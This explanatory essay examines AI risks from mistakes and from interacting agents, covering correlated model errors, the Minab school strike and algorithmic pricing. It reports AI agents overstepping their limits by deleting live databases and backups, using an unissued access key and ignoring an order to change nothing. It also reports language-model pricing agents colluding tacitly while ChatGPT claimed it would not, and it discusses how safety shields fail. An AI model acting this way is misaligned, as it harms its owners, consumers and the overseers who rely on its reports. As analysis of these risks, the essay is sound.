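The fullest published reason for leaving mistakes out of a safety plan comes from Shah and colleagues, who find it "relatively implausible that a mistake by itself could lead to severe harm". Their argument has four premises:

1. A mistake has no adversary behind it, so standard safety practices such as testing can greatly reduce the risk.
2. Those practices have already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, and should work about as well on AI mistakes.
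3. Where people already have to defend against attackers, the same defences should be strong enough to stop errors.
4. Mistakes come from a lack of ability or information, and developers are already working hard to make their systems more capable.

Shah and colleagues concede that mistakes could do much more harm as AI systems take more actions in the world, and that human mistakes have a good record partly because the paper sets a high threshold for severe harm. The argument is strong for a single error in a well-protected system, but much weaker when many copies of a system share a fault or when nobody has installed the protections.

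### Errors with no adversary behind them

An attacker looks for the weakest point in a defence, hides the preparations and tries again after failing, whereas a mistake involves no such effort to cause harm. This difference matters most for disasters that take many correct steps. Making a biological weapon, for example, is long and difficult work, and a confused AI system would have to complete every step in the right order by accident.

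But with some existing machinery, a wrong command is enough to cause a disaster. An AI agent that controls a dam or a missile battery could do so without having to build anything first. Deterrence can't prevent such mistakes either, because a threat of punishment can't stop a system from causing damage it has not predicted. Shah and colleagues observe that laws, police and the threat of prison are fairly effective at preventing deliberate severe harm, partly by making it unappealing.

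They answer that few settings allow a small number of non-adversarial actions to cause severe harm. This is probably true, and operators of dams and missile batteries usually install locks and alarms to guard against human error. The first premise therefore depends heavily on the second, which is about how well such precautions work.

### The record of industrial safety

Commercial aviation is the best evidence for the second premise. Airlines fly millions of flights a year with crews who get tired and make mistakes, and very few crash. Other industries have had disasters. In 1984, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed several thousand people. The plant's parent company, Union Carbide, blamed a saboteur, but most outside accounts attribute the leak to poor maintenance and safety equipment that was out of service. Belarus has estimated that the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident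 cost it $235 billion over thirty years.

Bhopal reaches OpenAI's threshold for severe harm because of its deaths, and Chernobyl because of its cost. Neither clearly meets Shah and colleagues' standard of significantly harming humanity. So whether safety engineering has made severe harm from human mistakes "extremely unlikely" depends on which definition a developer uses.

The phrase "by itself" also narrows the question, because very few human errors in history could have caused a disaster by themselves. At Bhopal, water got into a tank of toxic chemicals while the refrigeration was off and the equipment meant to neutralise escaping gas was not working. No single error there would have killed thousands. A developer who asks only whether an AI mistake could cause a disaster by itself will therefore nearly always answer no.

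In the 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, which grew out of work on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, the sociologist Charles Perrow studied how small failures combine. Perrow argued that a system with two properties will eventually have a serious accident, however careful its staff are. The first is interactive complexity, meaning that parts affect each other in ways that operators neither expect nor can easily see. The second is tight coupling, meaning that one step follows another so quickly, and with so little slack, that nobody can step in. Extra safety devices can make matters worse by adding complexity. In 1966, metal plates that engineers had added to the Fermi reactor near Detroit as a safety measure came loose, blocked the flow of coolant and caused part of the fuel to melt.

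Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, challenged this pessimism. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant, which were complex and tightly coupled but had very few serious accidents, and called them high-reliability organisations. On a carrier, for instance, even a junior sailor who sees a danger can halt flight operations. Crews rehearse constantly, check each other's work and report their own errors without fear of punishment.

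The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of close calls with American nuclear weapons. The American nuclear command had as much money and motive to be highly reliable as any organisation. Yet on 28 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators reported that a missile from Cuba was heading for Florida. Somebody had been running a training tape of a simulated attack just as a satellite appeared over the horizon. Air defence commanders learned that the warning was false only when nothing exploded. Sagan concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow, although none of the close calls led to a nuclear explosion.

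AI agents have both of Perrow's properties. Nobody can fully trace how a large model arrives at an output, and an agent can complete a damaging series of actions in seconds. The practices of high-reliability organisations also depend on spare time and long experience with the same equipment, but AI developers replace their models every few months. However, engineers can record everything an agent does and rerun the failure, which they can't do with a pilot.

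Shah and colleagues cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, whose view lies between the two theories. Leveson argues that accidents come from inadequate control over a whole system, and can happen even when every part works as specified. On this view, engineers can prevent disasters, but they have to analyse the model together with its data, its operators and the pressures on them. Shah and colleagues expect safety practices to keep working "as long as we continue to apply these" to AI, but we may not continue to do so.

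### When many copies fail together

Even careful engineering may work less well for AI than for people. Human operators differ in training, mood and experience, so they tend to make different mistakes at different times. Copies of one model have the same weaknesses, so many of them could fail together, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

Suppose that 1,000 AI controllers each run part of a power network, and that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on any given day. One failure causes a local power cut, but 100 failures on the same day would bring down the whole network. If the failures are independent, one controller will fail about every ten days. Five or more would fail on the same day about once in 36,000 years. The chance that 100 or more fail on a given day is effectively zero, at about 6 in 10^261.

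Now suppose that 1% of each controller's chance of failure comes from a fault they all share. Each controller is as reliable as before. But the shared fault has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of appearing each day, and when it appears, all 1,000 controllers fail.

| | All failures independent | 1% of the failure probability shared |
|---|---|---|
| How often one controller fails | Once in 27 years | Once in 27 years |
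| Average failures per day in the fleet | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| How often the whole fleet fails on one day | Practically never | Once in 2,700 years |
| How often this happens to some fleet among 1,000 | Practically never | Once in 2.7 years |

The last row assumes that each of the 1,000 fleets has its own independent shared fault. If all of them ran on the same model and had the same fault, the failure would again happen about once in 2,700 years, but it would hit a million controllers at once. The average number of failures would be the same in every case, but severe harm depends more on how many failures happen together than on the average.

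Ordinary reliability figures would not reveal the problem, since the first two rows of the table are identical. A bigger trial of the same fleet wouldn't help much either, because watching 1,000 controllers for a day gives the shared fault only one chance to appear, compared with 1,000 for each separate fault. From observation alone, an operator would need about 8,200 years without a fleet-wide failure to be 95% confident that the rate was no higher than one per million days.

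The main weakness of this example is that copies with a shared flaw fail together only if they meet the condition that triggers it at the same time. If a model misreads one rare type of sensor, its copies will fail one by one as they encounter that sensor, and engineers can fix the rest after the first few failures. Identical copies are an advantage here because one patch repairs all of them, whereas an airline has to retrain every pilot. The dangerous triggers are those that reach every copy at once, such as a heatwave, a corrupted data feed or a software update. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The outage, which was not caused by an AI model or an attacker, grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world.

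Buying models from several companies should help, but less than it would if their errors were independent. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice legal questions. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models each had 80% accuracy and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right more than 99% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote did not always select the correct answer.

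*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasts of 568 events by models from three rival companies (GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model). The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly. Earlier research found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. At 0.77, averaging three equally good forecasts reduces the variance of the error by about 15%, compared with 67% if the errors were independent.

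Part of that correlation is unavoidable, because every forecaster gets surprising events wrong. GPT-4o is also an old model, and neither study tested systems that control anything. Still, both studies give reason to doubt that a second model will catch the first one's errors.

### Defences built for attackers

A company that prepares for hackers limits what each account can do, requires two people to approve dangerous commands, and keeps copies of its data where an intruder can't reach them. These defences also protect it from an AI agent's mistakes, so Shah and colleagues' third premise is sound where they exist and apply to the agent.

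In July 2025, an AI agent made by the software company Replit deleted the live database of the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, who had told it to make no changes. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that an agent in the programming tool Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds in April 2026. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) describes what seems to be the same incident, at a startup called PocketOS. In Smith's account, the agent was running on Anthropic's Claude Opus, found an access key in the company's code, used it to reach the live database, and deleted the backups too.

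Three months later, Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it, according to Antipov (2026, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ["The database is destroyed. It is my fault"]). Backups restored only part of the data. In October, an agent reportedly deleted the final cut of an entire season of a Swedish reality competition (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* adds that the agent had unsupervised access to the production server. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, allegedly deleted 48,000 of a developer's files in 103 seconds.

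Not all of these were mistakes in Shah and colleagues' sense. An agent that uses a key nobody gave it, or ignores an instruction to change nothing, looks more like a case of misalignment. Opus 5's confusion between two databases fits the definition of a mistake better. In either case, the owners would have lost much less if the agents had lacked permission to delete live data, or if complete backups had been kept where the agents couldn't reach them.

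The accidents therefore support Shah and colleagues' claim that standard precautions work, but count against the assumption that people will apply them. Defences against outsiders usually don't stop a trusted insider, and an agent with an employee's access is an insider. Speed also matters, because a supervisor who notices a bad command after ten seconds can still stop a slow human colleague, but would have been too late at PocketOS.

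None of this damage was close to severe, because each agent could reach only one organisation's data. Nobody can calculate an accident rate from the reports, because nobody knows how many agents were at work without incident. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, counts 188 cases in which AI agents did damage without an attacker, but Cyera sells products for controlling such agents, so it has an interest in the problem looking large.

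### Whether better systems make fewer dangerous errors

The fourth premise is also the first of the four remedies that Shah and colleagues recommend. A system that understands sarcasm won't advise anyone to put glue on pizza, and an agent with better judgment might ask for a missing maintenance record before it sends power through the line. Developers also have a commercial incentive to make these improvements, because customers want systems that make fewer errors.

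However, people give better systems more tasks and more important ones. If a new model makes a tenth as many errors, but its operator moves it to work where each error does twenty times as much damage, the expected harm doubles. People also check a reliable system less carefully. This tendency to defer to a machine is called automation bias, and it grows as a system builds the record of reliability that developers want.

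As models become more accurate, they may make fewer errors, but a larger share of those errors may be common to several systems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared many models and found that more accurate models were more likely to agree with each other when both were wrong. Some of this overlap had an obvious source, such as one model being built from another. But one Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99.8% of the questions they both got wrong, though they have no publicly known connection.

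Fleet-wide failures could still become rarer if improvement reduces shared errors fast enough, even as they make up a larger share of the remaining failures. Nobody has measured this for systems that control real equipment. The premise also applies less well to mistakes caused by missing information than to those caused by missing ability, because a more capable agent can look harder for a fact but can't find one that nobody has recorded.

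### New technologies and military use

Shah and colleagues grant that severe harm from a mistake is most plausible in two settings. One is scientific research, where an AI system might develop a harmful technology without realising the danger. Their example is mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses. Scientists have had good reasons to be interested in it. For example, mirror-image drugs could last longer in the body because enzymes struggle to break them down. But in December 2024, 38 scientists warned that mirror bacteria might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and spread with few natural enemies.

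Because of that warning, an AI system today can look up the danger. Shah and colleagues worry about the next such technology, for which no warning exists. An AI system could propose it in good faith, a laboratory could follow the proposal correctly, and people might not notice a problem until they had created an organism that nobody could take back. A laboratory still has to build it, which gives other people a chance to object, but they can do so only if they know more than the system does.

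The other setting is military, where Shah and colleagues say that extreme stakes and strong competition could together lead commanders to deploy AI despite the risks. This concession applies beyond armed forces, because other organisations are in the same position. Banks compete on speed, and AI developers compete to release models early. Competition could likewise lead the operator of a power grid or a payment system to skip precautions, though regulators have more power over these operators than over an army at war.

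### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported that a US airstrike killed 157 people, including 123 children (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). The mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reported that, as of 26 November, the Pentagon had still not released the findings of its own investigation, so what follows comes mostly from unnamed officials.

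US forces were using the Maven Smart System, made by Palantir. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the system combined radar signals, satellite images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield and suggested ways to carry out strikes. With Maven's help, the United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

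The accounts agree that US records were out of date. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and the targeting database still listed it as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. By the time of the strike, the school had its own walls and entrances, and satellite images showed a playground. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), which draws largely on Bloomberg's reporting, explains that at least some analysts had noticed, but nobody put the information into the main database.

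The role of AI is disputed. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, who blamed the human analysts. They said the compound was probably on a list that people had compiled over decades, and that the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since an internet search could have revealed the school.

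Bloomberg's later sources, who were involved in the Pentagon's internal review, said AI played a larger role. They said that Maven had recommended the site as a target, that some staff trusted its recommendations too much, and that the system had cut the time needed to produce target lists from hours to minutes. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) also reported that the Pentagon's investigation had found that AI-assisted targeting and outdated intelligence were among the causes of the strike. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the strike, and David Petraeus, a retired US general, believes a person made the final decision. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems in the war largely did what their designers had programmed them to do.

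If Bloomberg's sources are right, Maven's recommendation closely resembles the power-grid agent's error. The software may have worked as intended, but it lacked a fact about its surroundings. If Albergotti's sources are right, Minab was a human mistake that a better AI system might have caught. Either way, Minab doesn't show that an AI mistake can cause severe harm by itself. The stale record, the hurried review and the human approval all contributed, and the death toll, though terrible, is far below the thousands in OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

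It does show how several checks can fail for one reason. Albergotti notes that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new satellite images with old ones. If Maven and the reviewers relied on the same stale record, the reviewers' approval added very little. A military that hits 1,000 targets a day also acts on any other stale records in its target list much faster than before. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on protecting civilians, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often come from unchallenged assumptions, and that AI that simply copies existing military tasks can speed up such errors.

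People may also fail to use contrary evidence they have. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, law professor Crootof (2026) recalls that in 1988 the combat system of the warship USS Vincennes labelled an Iranian airliner as a fighter jet. The crew had data that contradicted the label, including the aircraft's size, but they shot the airliner down, killing 290 people. Crootof concludes that putting a human in the loop doesn't solve the problem unless the whole decision process is well designed.

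After 2022 the Pentagon hired about 166 people to reduce civilian harm, but it eliminated their positions under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, according to Crootof. Bloomberg reported that specialists in civilian harm did not assess the Minab site, and linked their absence to staff cuts. A high-reliability organisation would have kept those specialists, especially as its targeting got faster.

### The other three remedies

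Besides making systems more capable, Shah and colleagues recommend keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes. Perrow similarly advised abandoning some technologies because nobody could make them safe enough. Shah and colleagues give the example of nuclear weapons. The leaders of the United States and China have both affirmed that people must control any decision to use such weapons.

A ban like this works when everyone can see the stakes in advance, but nobody knows the stakes of a new compound before studying it. Extreme stakes can also build up from ordinary ones. Each of the 1,000 power controllers could cause only a local power cut, so a regulator who judged them one at a time might reasonably approve them all without ever considering the danger of a fleet-wide failure.

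Their third remedy is a "shield", a separate system that checks each action before it takes effect. Google used one to keep conditions in its data centres within a safe range while an AI system controlled the cooling. Shields work best when engineers can write down what is safe. They can specify a maximum temperature or the load a power line can carry, but they have no equally simple rule for whether a building is a school.

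A shield also needs to fail at different times from the system it checks. Suppose a controller gives a dangerous command once in 10,000 days, and its shield misses one dangerous command in 100. If the failures are independent, a dangerous command gets through about once in 2,700 years. If the shield is built on the same model and misses half of the controller's dangerous commands, one gets through about every 55 years.

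Checking an AI system's output against different information can help more than having a second model review the same data. At Minab, another model reading the old database would probably have made the same error, but a simple program with a current map might not have. Some targeting experts later suggested automatically comparing targets with public services such as Google Maps and sending any mismatch to a person, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. US Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026).

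The last remedy is staged deployment. Developers test a system widely, then use it in increasingly important settings and fix problems as they appear, as companies have done with self-driving cars. The approach suits errors common enough to show up while the stakes are still low. It would not reveal a shared fault that appears once in 2,700 years, and it offers little protection against a new organism that spreads after its first release.

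Staging does limit how many copies receive a new fault at the same time. If an operator updates 10 of the 1,000 controllers and waits a week, a fault that the update triggers immediately will stop only those 10. Staged releases were already standard in much of the software industry by 2024, but CrowdStrike had not staged the update that crashed millions of computers that year. It adopted staged releases for that type of update afterward.

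## How can many AI systems cause harm when none of them malfunctions?

AI systems can cause harm through the way they react to one another, even when each one follows its instructions and serves its owner well. Together they can crash a market, use up a shared resource or overcharge the public. Unlike the CrowdStrike outage, this kind of harm may not begin with a fault that engineers can find and repair.

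Hammond and colleagues sort these failures by whether the agents share a goal and whether people want them to cooperate. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to reach an outcome that would have been better for some of them and worse for none. In collusion, agents cooperate when people want them to compete, for example as sellers in a market.

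### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Miscoordination can happen when a problem has several good solutions that don't work together, such as driving on the left and driving on the right. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as drivers do in the United States, and another to pull over to the left, as drivers do in India. When the two copies shared a simulated road, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, although each followed the rule it had learned. Copies without this training failed in only 2 of 40. Better communication between agents should solve most problems of this kind, except when agents have no time to communicate.

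Communication helps less with conflict, because the agents want different things. An AI assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes and let its user decide later. This suits the user, but if everyone's assistant did it, many people couldn't get a table even though the restaurants were half empty. The stakes are higher in war, which Rivera and colleagues studied in a 2024 experiment where language models ran eight simulated countries. All five models tested escalated in some way, even from a neutral start and with peaceful options available. Hammond and colleagues warn that more capable agents could make conflict and collusion worse, since they would pursue their clashing or shared interests more effectively.

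The best real-world case of collusion comes from German petrol stations, many of which began using adaptive pricing software in 2017. Where two competing stations both adopted it, their profit margins rose by 28%. Where only one did, margins did not change, which suggests that the increase came from the programs' effect on each other. This software was much simpler than a language model, and no one had to tell it to collude.

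### Seven risk factors

Hammond and colleagues also list seven conditions that make these failures more likely, whatever the agents' goals. Of these, network effects, selection pressures and destabilising dynamics best explain how well-behaved agents cause harm.

Network effects arise because one agent's output becomes another's input. In one test, GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles and answered factual questions about each version. It got about 96% right at first but under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Losing about 6% of the remaining correct answers at each step would produce that fall, and a reader who checked a single rewrite might well accept it. Networks can also spread errors quickly. If every agent that receives a false claim passes it to one new agent at each step, the claim reaches a million agents in 20 steps.

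Developers and customers create selection pressures when they choose which agents to keep, copy or drop. If customers keep whichever agent gets more than its rivals, pushy and deceptive agents will spread, even if nobody set out to build one. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) ran a small version of this process using a repeated game in which players had an incentive to be selfish. Each generation of agents could inherit successful strategies from the last. Groups of Claude agents cooperated about 80–90% of the time throughout. GPT-4 groups started at about 70% and declined, and Gemini groups often fell below 60%. The models had similar abilities, so an ordinary capability test would not have predicted the difference. All three companies have since replaced these models several times, so the ranking may have changed.

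Destabilising dynamics occur when agents keep adjusting to one another. In 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs raised the price of a biology textbook on Amazon to about $24 million. One program set its price at 0.998 times the other's, to be slightly cheaper. The other set its price at about 1.27 times the first one's. Each round therefore multiplied both prices by about 1.27, doubling them every three rounds. Either rule would have been sensible against a rival with a fixed price.

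The other four factors are less central here:

- Information asymmetries: a buyer and a seller can miss a deal that would suit both, because neither can trust what the other reports.
- Commitment and trust: agents that cannot make binding promises miss chances to cooperate, but agents that can may also bind themselves to threats. The Soviet Union built its "Dead Hand" system to guarantee nuclear retaliation if its leaders were dead, which left little chance to stop a launch that began by mistake.
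- Emergent agency: a group may gain abilities or goals that none of its members has. For example, separate tools for planning research, predicting how molecules behave and making chemicals might together develop a dangerous compound. Hammond and colleagues call this speculative and know of no clear case among advanced agents.
- Multi-agent security: attackers can use many agents at once, or corrupt one agent to reach the rest. Most of this is misuse.

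### A cascade among six agents

Suppose six AI agents each hold shares for a different owner. Each has orders to sell once the price is at or below a set limit, a common way to cap a loss. Two agents have a limit of 98, two have 96 and two have 94. Each sale lowers the price by 2. The price starts at 100, and bad news takes it to 98.

| Who sells | Price before | Price after |
|---|---|---|
| The two agents with a limit of 98 | 98 | 94 |
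| The two agents with a limit of 96 | 94 | 90 |
| The two agents with a limit of 94 | 90 | 86 |

The news lowered the price by 2, and the agents lowered it by another 12. If the news had lowered the price only to 99, no agent would have sold.

If any one agent were removed, the other five would all still sell, so the price would be 88. By the counterfactual test, most of the harm is therefore structural. Removing both agents with a limit of 98 would have prevented every sale, but neither owner could have done that alone.

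Testing the agents one at a time would not reveal the danger. With the price at 98, an agent with a limit of 98 would sell and take the price to 96, while an agent with a lower limit would do nothing. A developer who tested all six separately would therefore never see a price below 96. Testing all six together would show the crash, but rival owners have little reason to tell each other their limits.

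The outcome also depends on how many buyers there are. If buyers are plentiful and each sale lowers the price by only 0.5, the two agents with a limit of 98 sell, the price falls to 97, and the selling stops. If each sale lowers the price by 1, all six agents sell and the price ends at 92. Whether the same agents are dangerous can therefore vary between markets, and within one market over a single day.

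### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about 36 minutes. The Dow Jones index lost roughly 1,000 points, most of them in a few minutes. Staff at two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission, published an account of the crash that September. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes it at length.

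Investors were already nervous because of economic news from Europe. At 2:32 pm, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 "E-mini" contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. The value of an E-mini follows the S&P 500 share index. The company used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, were among the first buyers. They rarely hold contracts for long, and soon they were selling too. Between 2:41 and 2:44 the price fell by about 3%. Other traders bought the cheap E-minis and sold shares to profit from the price difference, which pushed share prices down too.

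With few other buyers left, the high-frequency traders passed the same contracts back and forth. The official report, quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, called this a "hot potato" effect. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. These trades added to the volume that the mutual fund's program used to set its selling pace. Volume during the crash was nearly eight times as high as earlier in the day, so the 9% rule required selling nearly eight times as fast, however few real buyers remained.

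By 2:45:28, buyers' outstanding orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the morning's level. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. The price, which had fallen 5.1% in 13 minutes, steadied when trading resumed and rose 6.4% in the next 23 minutes.

Some individual shares went on falling. Like the owners of the six agents, many of the shares' owners had left orders to sell if the price dropped, and those orders now met very few buyers. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels, and exchanges later cancelled these trades.

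### Disputes over the cause

The press widely identified the seller as the investment firm Waddell & Reed. According to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), the firm replied that possibly 250 other investors had traded the same contract that day and that it had not meant to disrupt the market. Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last contracts available at each price before slower traders could.

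In another paper called *The Flash Crash*, Menkveld and Yueshen point to the withdrawal of traders who normally keep prices in line across exchanges. Without them, a large seller could reach only the buyers on one exchange. In an article for INSEAD Knowledge, they add that the shares whose prices first drifted apart were also the first to crash.

In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large sell orders that he never intended to fill. The CFTC alleged that these orders had "directly contributed" to the crash (Nautilus, *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters*). Sarao later pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing fake orders. However, *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) found it highly unlikely that the fake orders had caused the crash.

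These disputes affect how to classify the crash. If Sarao's orders were essential, it was partly misuse. If the mutual fund's sale was essential, a price limit in one program might have prevented the crash, which would then fail the counterfactual test. The official account fits this second reading fairly well. Even with that limit, the underlying risk would have remained, because another large seller could have set off a similar crash. Markets had further flash crashes in 2013, after hackers posted a false report of explosions at the White House, and in 2019. Bart Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, wrote of the 2010 crash that there was "no one culprit" (Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*). Nautilus compares modern markets to nuclear power plants, because they have both properties that Perrow associated with inevitable accidents.

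The crash was also much less harmful than it looked. Most prices had recovered by 3:08 pm, and Kirilenko and colleagues think such events probably do little harm to markets' ability to allocate resources and risks. These programs also followed fairly simple rules, so the crash is weak evidence about whether agents that can reason would have stopped selling sooner or joined in faster.

### Pricing agents

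In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Each agent saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for its next round. Each was instructed to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of cooperating with the rival or punishing it for low prices. The agents could not communicate, and nobody told them that their rival was a computer.

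The experiment's demand formula shows why high prices are hard to sustain. With a unit cost of 1, two firms competing normally in a single round would each charge about 1.47, while a monopolist who owned both would charge about 1.92.

| A's price | B's price | A's profit per round | B's profit per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | 1.47 | 22 | 22 |
| 1.92 | 1.92 | 34 | 34 |
| 1.66 | 1.92 | 41 | 20 |

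Both firms earn more when they both charge 1.92, but A can then raise its profit from 34 to 41 by undercutting B. A has no reason to keep its price at 1.92 unless it expects B to respond with lower prices later.

Fish and colleagues ran the experiment 21 times with each of two prompts. One repeated that the agent should protect profits, and the other mentioned that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. Prices were above the competitive level with both prompts. With the prompt about profits, they were considerably higher, sometimes even above the monopoly price, and the firms' total profit came close to a monopolist's.

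The agents often wrote in their notes that they wanted to avoid price wars. To test whether this affected their behavior, the researchers rewound the runs to an early round, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let the agent continue. The agent then set substantially higher prices. The agents also tended to cut prices after a rival's cut and raise them after a rival's increase, much as human cartels do to enforce their agreements.

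In February 2026, Fish and colleagues found the same pattern with GPT-5.2, set to a high level of reasoning. The pattern also held when demand changed randomly, when products differed in quality, and when the paired agents had different prompts. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it said that it would not, which might have falsely reassured a merchant who asked beforehand.

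*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) tests a harsher market, in which the products are identical and the cheaper seller gets every customer. Most standard learning programs end up charging little more than cost there. Language-model agents kept prices well above that level when they saw the full history of both sellers' prices and set a new price every round. They competed prices down when they saw only a summary of their own results and chose a mix of prices every 25 or 50 rounds.

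Bichler and colleagues tested which difference mattered by changing one feature at a time in a version of the first market, running each change five times. Hiding the rival's prices or summarising the history lowered prices most, while choosing a mix of prices instead of a single one made little difference. The runs varied widely, so the size of each effect is uncertain. But an auditor who examined only the model and its prompt would miss the features that mattered most.

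In one of their runs, two harmless-looking strategies combined to drive up prices. A simple program raised its price by one step after a sale and lowered it by one step after a round without a sale. From the third round, a language-model agent charged the same price as the program. The two sellers then split the customers, so the program made a sale every round and kept raising its price, and the agent followed. By round 21, both had reached the highest price allowed.

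Sellers may adopt such agents even when the agents do not keep prices high. Over 2,000 rounds against four standard learning programs, the agents given only summaries earned 71–72% of all profit, mostly by undercutting programs that were slow to learn. But a program that made full use of its rival's past prices earned 71% of the profit against one of the language-model agents given the full history.

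Differences between sellers can also undermine high prices. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) finds that high prices are harder to sustain when one agent gives less weight to future profits than the other, because that agent has more reason to undercut now. This is compatible with the result that agents with different prompts still kept prices high, since both prompts told the agent to maximise long-run profit.

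### Shared resources

The best-known test of conflict among language-model agents is GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024. A group of agents shares a lake of fish, a pasture or a river that their factories pollute. *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes the rules. The resource holds up to 100 units. In each round the agents say how much they want, and whatever they leave doubles, up to 100. If the resource falls below 5 units, it collapses. A game lasts at most 12 rounds.

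If five agents each take 10 units from a resource of 100, the remaining 50 grows back to 100. By repeating this each round, they can collect at least 600 units over the game. If each takes 11, the resource recovers only to 90, then 70, then 30, and runs out in the fourth round, after the group has collected only 195. Even if just one agent takes 11 and the others keep taking 10, the resource runs out in the sixth round.

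Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models, and even the best kept the resource from running out in only 54% of games. Agents did better when the prompt described what would happen if everyone took as much as they planned to. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most of the failures to poor reasoning about long-term consequences. However, *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites experiments in which stronger reasoning did not reliably bring cooperation, and in which capable models failed even when they would have lost nothing by coordinating. An agent that understands the long-term consequences may still take too much if it expects the others to.

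It is hard to say how the strongest current models would manage shared resources. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), for example, used GPT-4.1 and three models of similar age. The evidence that newer models still fail is therefore weaker for shared resources than for pricing.

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents sharing a fishery discussed possible rules, wrote them as short computer programs and voted on them. The rules could fine an agent for taking too much, move fish from one agent to another, or expel a member. In the hardest version, the catch alone could not support all five. The agents readily drafted laws that would have saved the group by removing members, but almost never passed them.

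Most people would also hesitate to vote for such a law, and an AI system that readily sacrificed members of its group would be alarming for other reasons. Still, the group had found a solution and lacked only the votes to adopt it, so evidence that an agent can propose a good rule is not enough to show that a group of such agents will follow one.

### Whether the results apply outside the laboratory

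These experiments leave out much of what limits harm in real life. The pricing agents faced one rival and the same market for hundreds of rounds. Real sellers usually have more competitors, and high prices attract new ones. But *Institutional AI* (2026) cites evidence that automated pricing is already widespread on Amazon's marketplace, which means much of the competition there is between programs. The German petrol stations had real customers, and their margins still rose.

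The results also depend on the prompt, which is another reason for caution. If a sentence about undercutting can lower prices substantially, the experiments have not measured a fixed tendency of the model, and different wording could probably lower prices further. But this sensitivity is also a problem for businesses, because a shop owner who tells an agent to focus on long-term profit has no reason to expect this wording to raise prices across the market.

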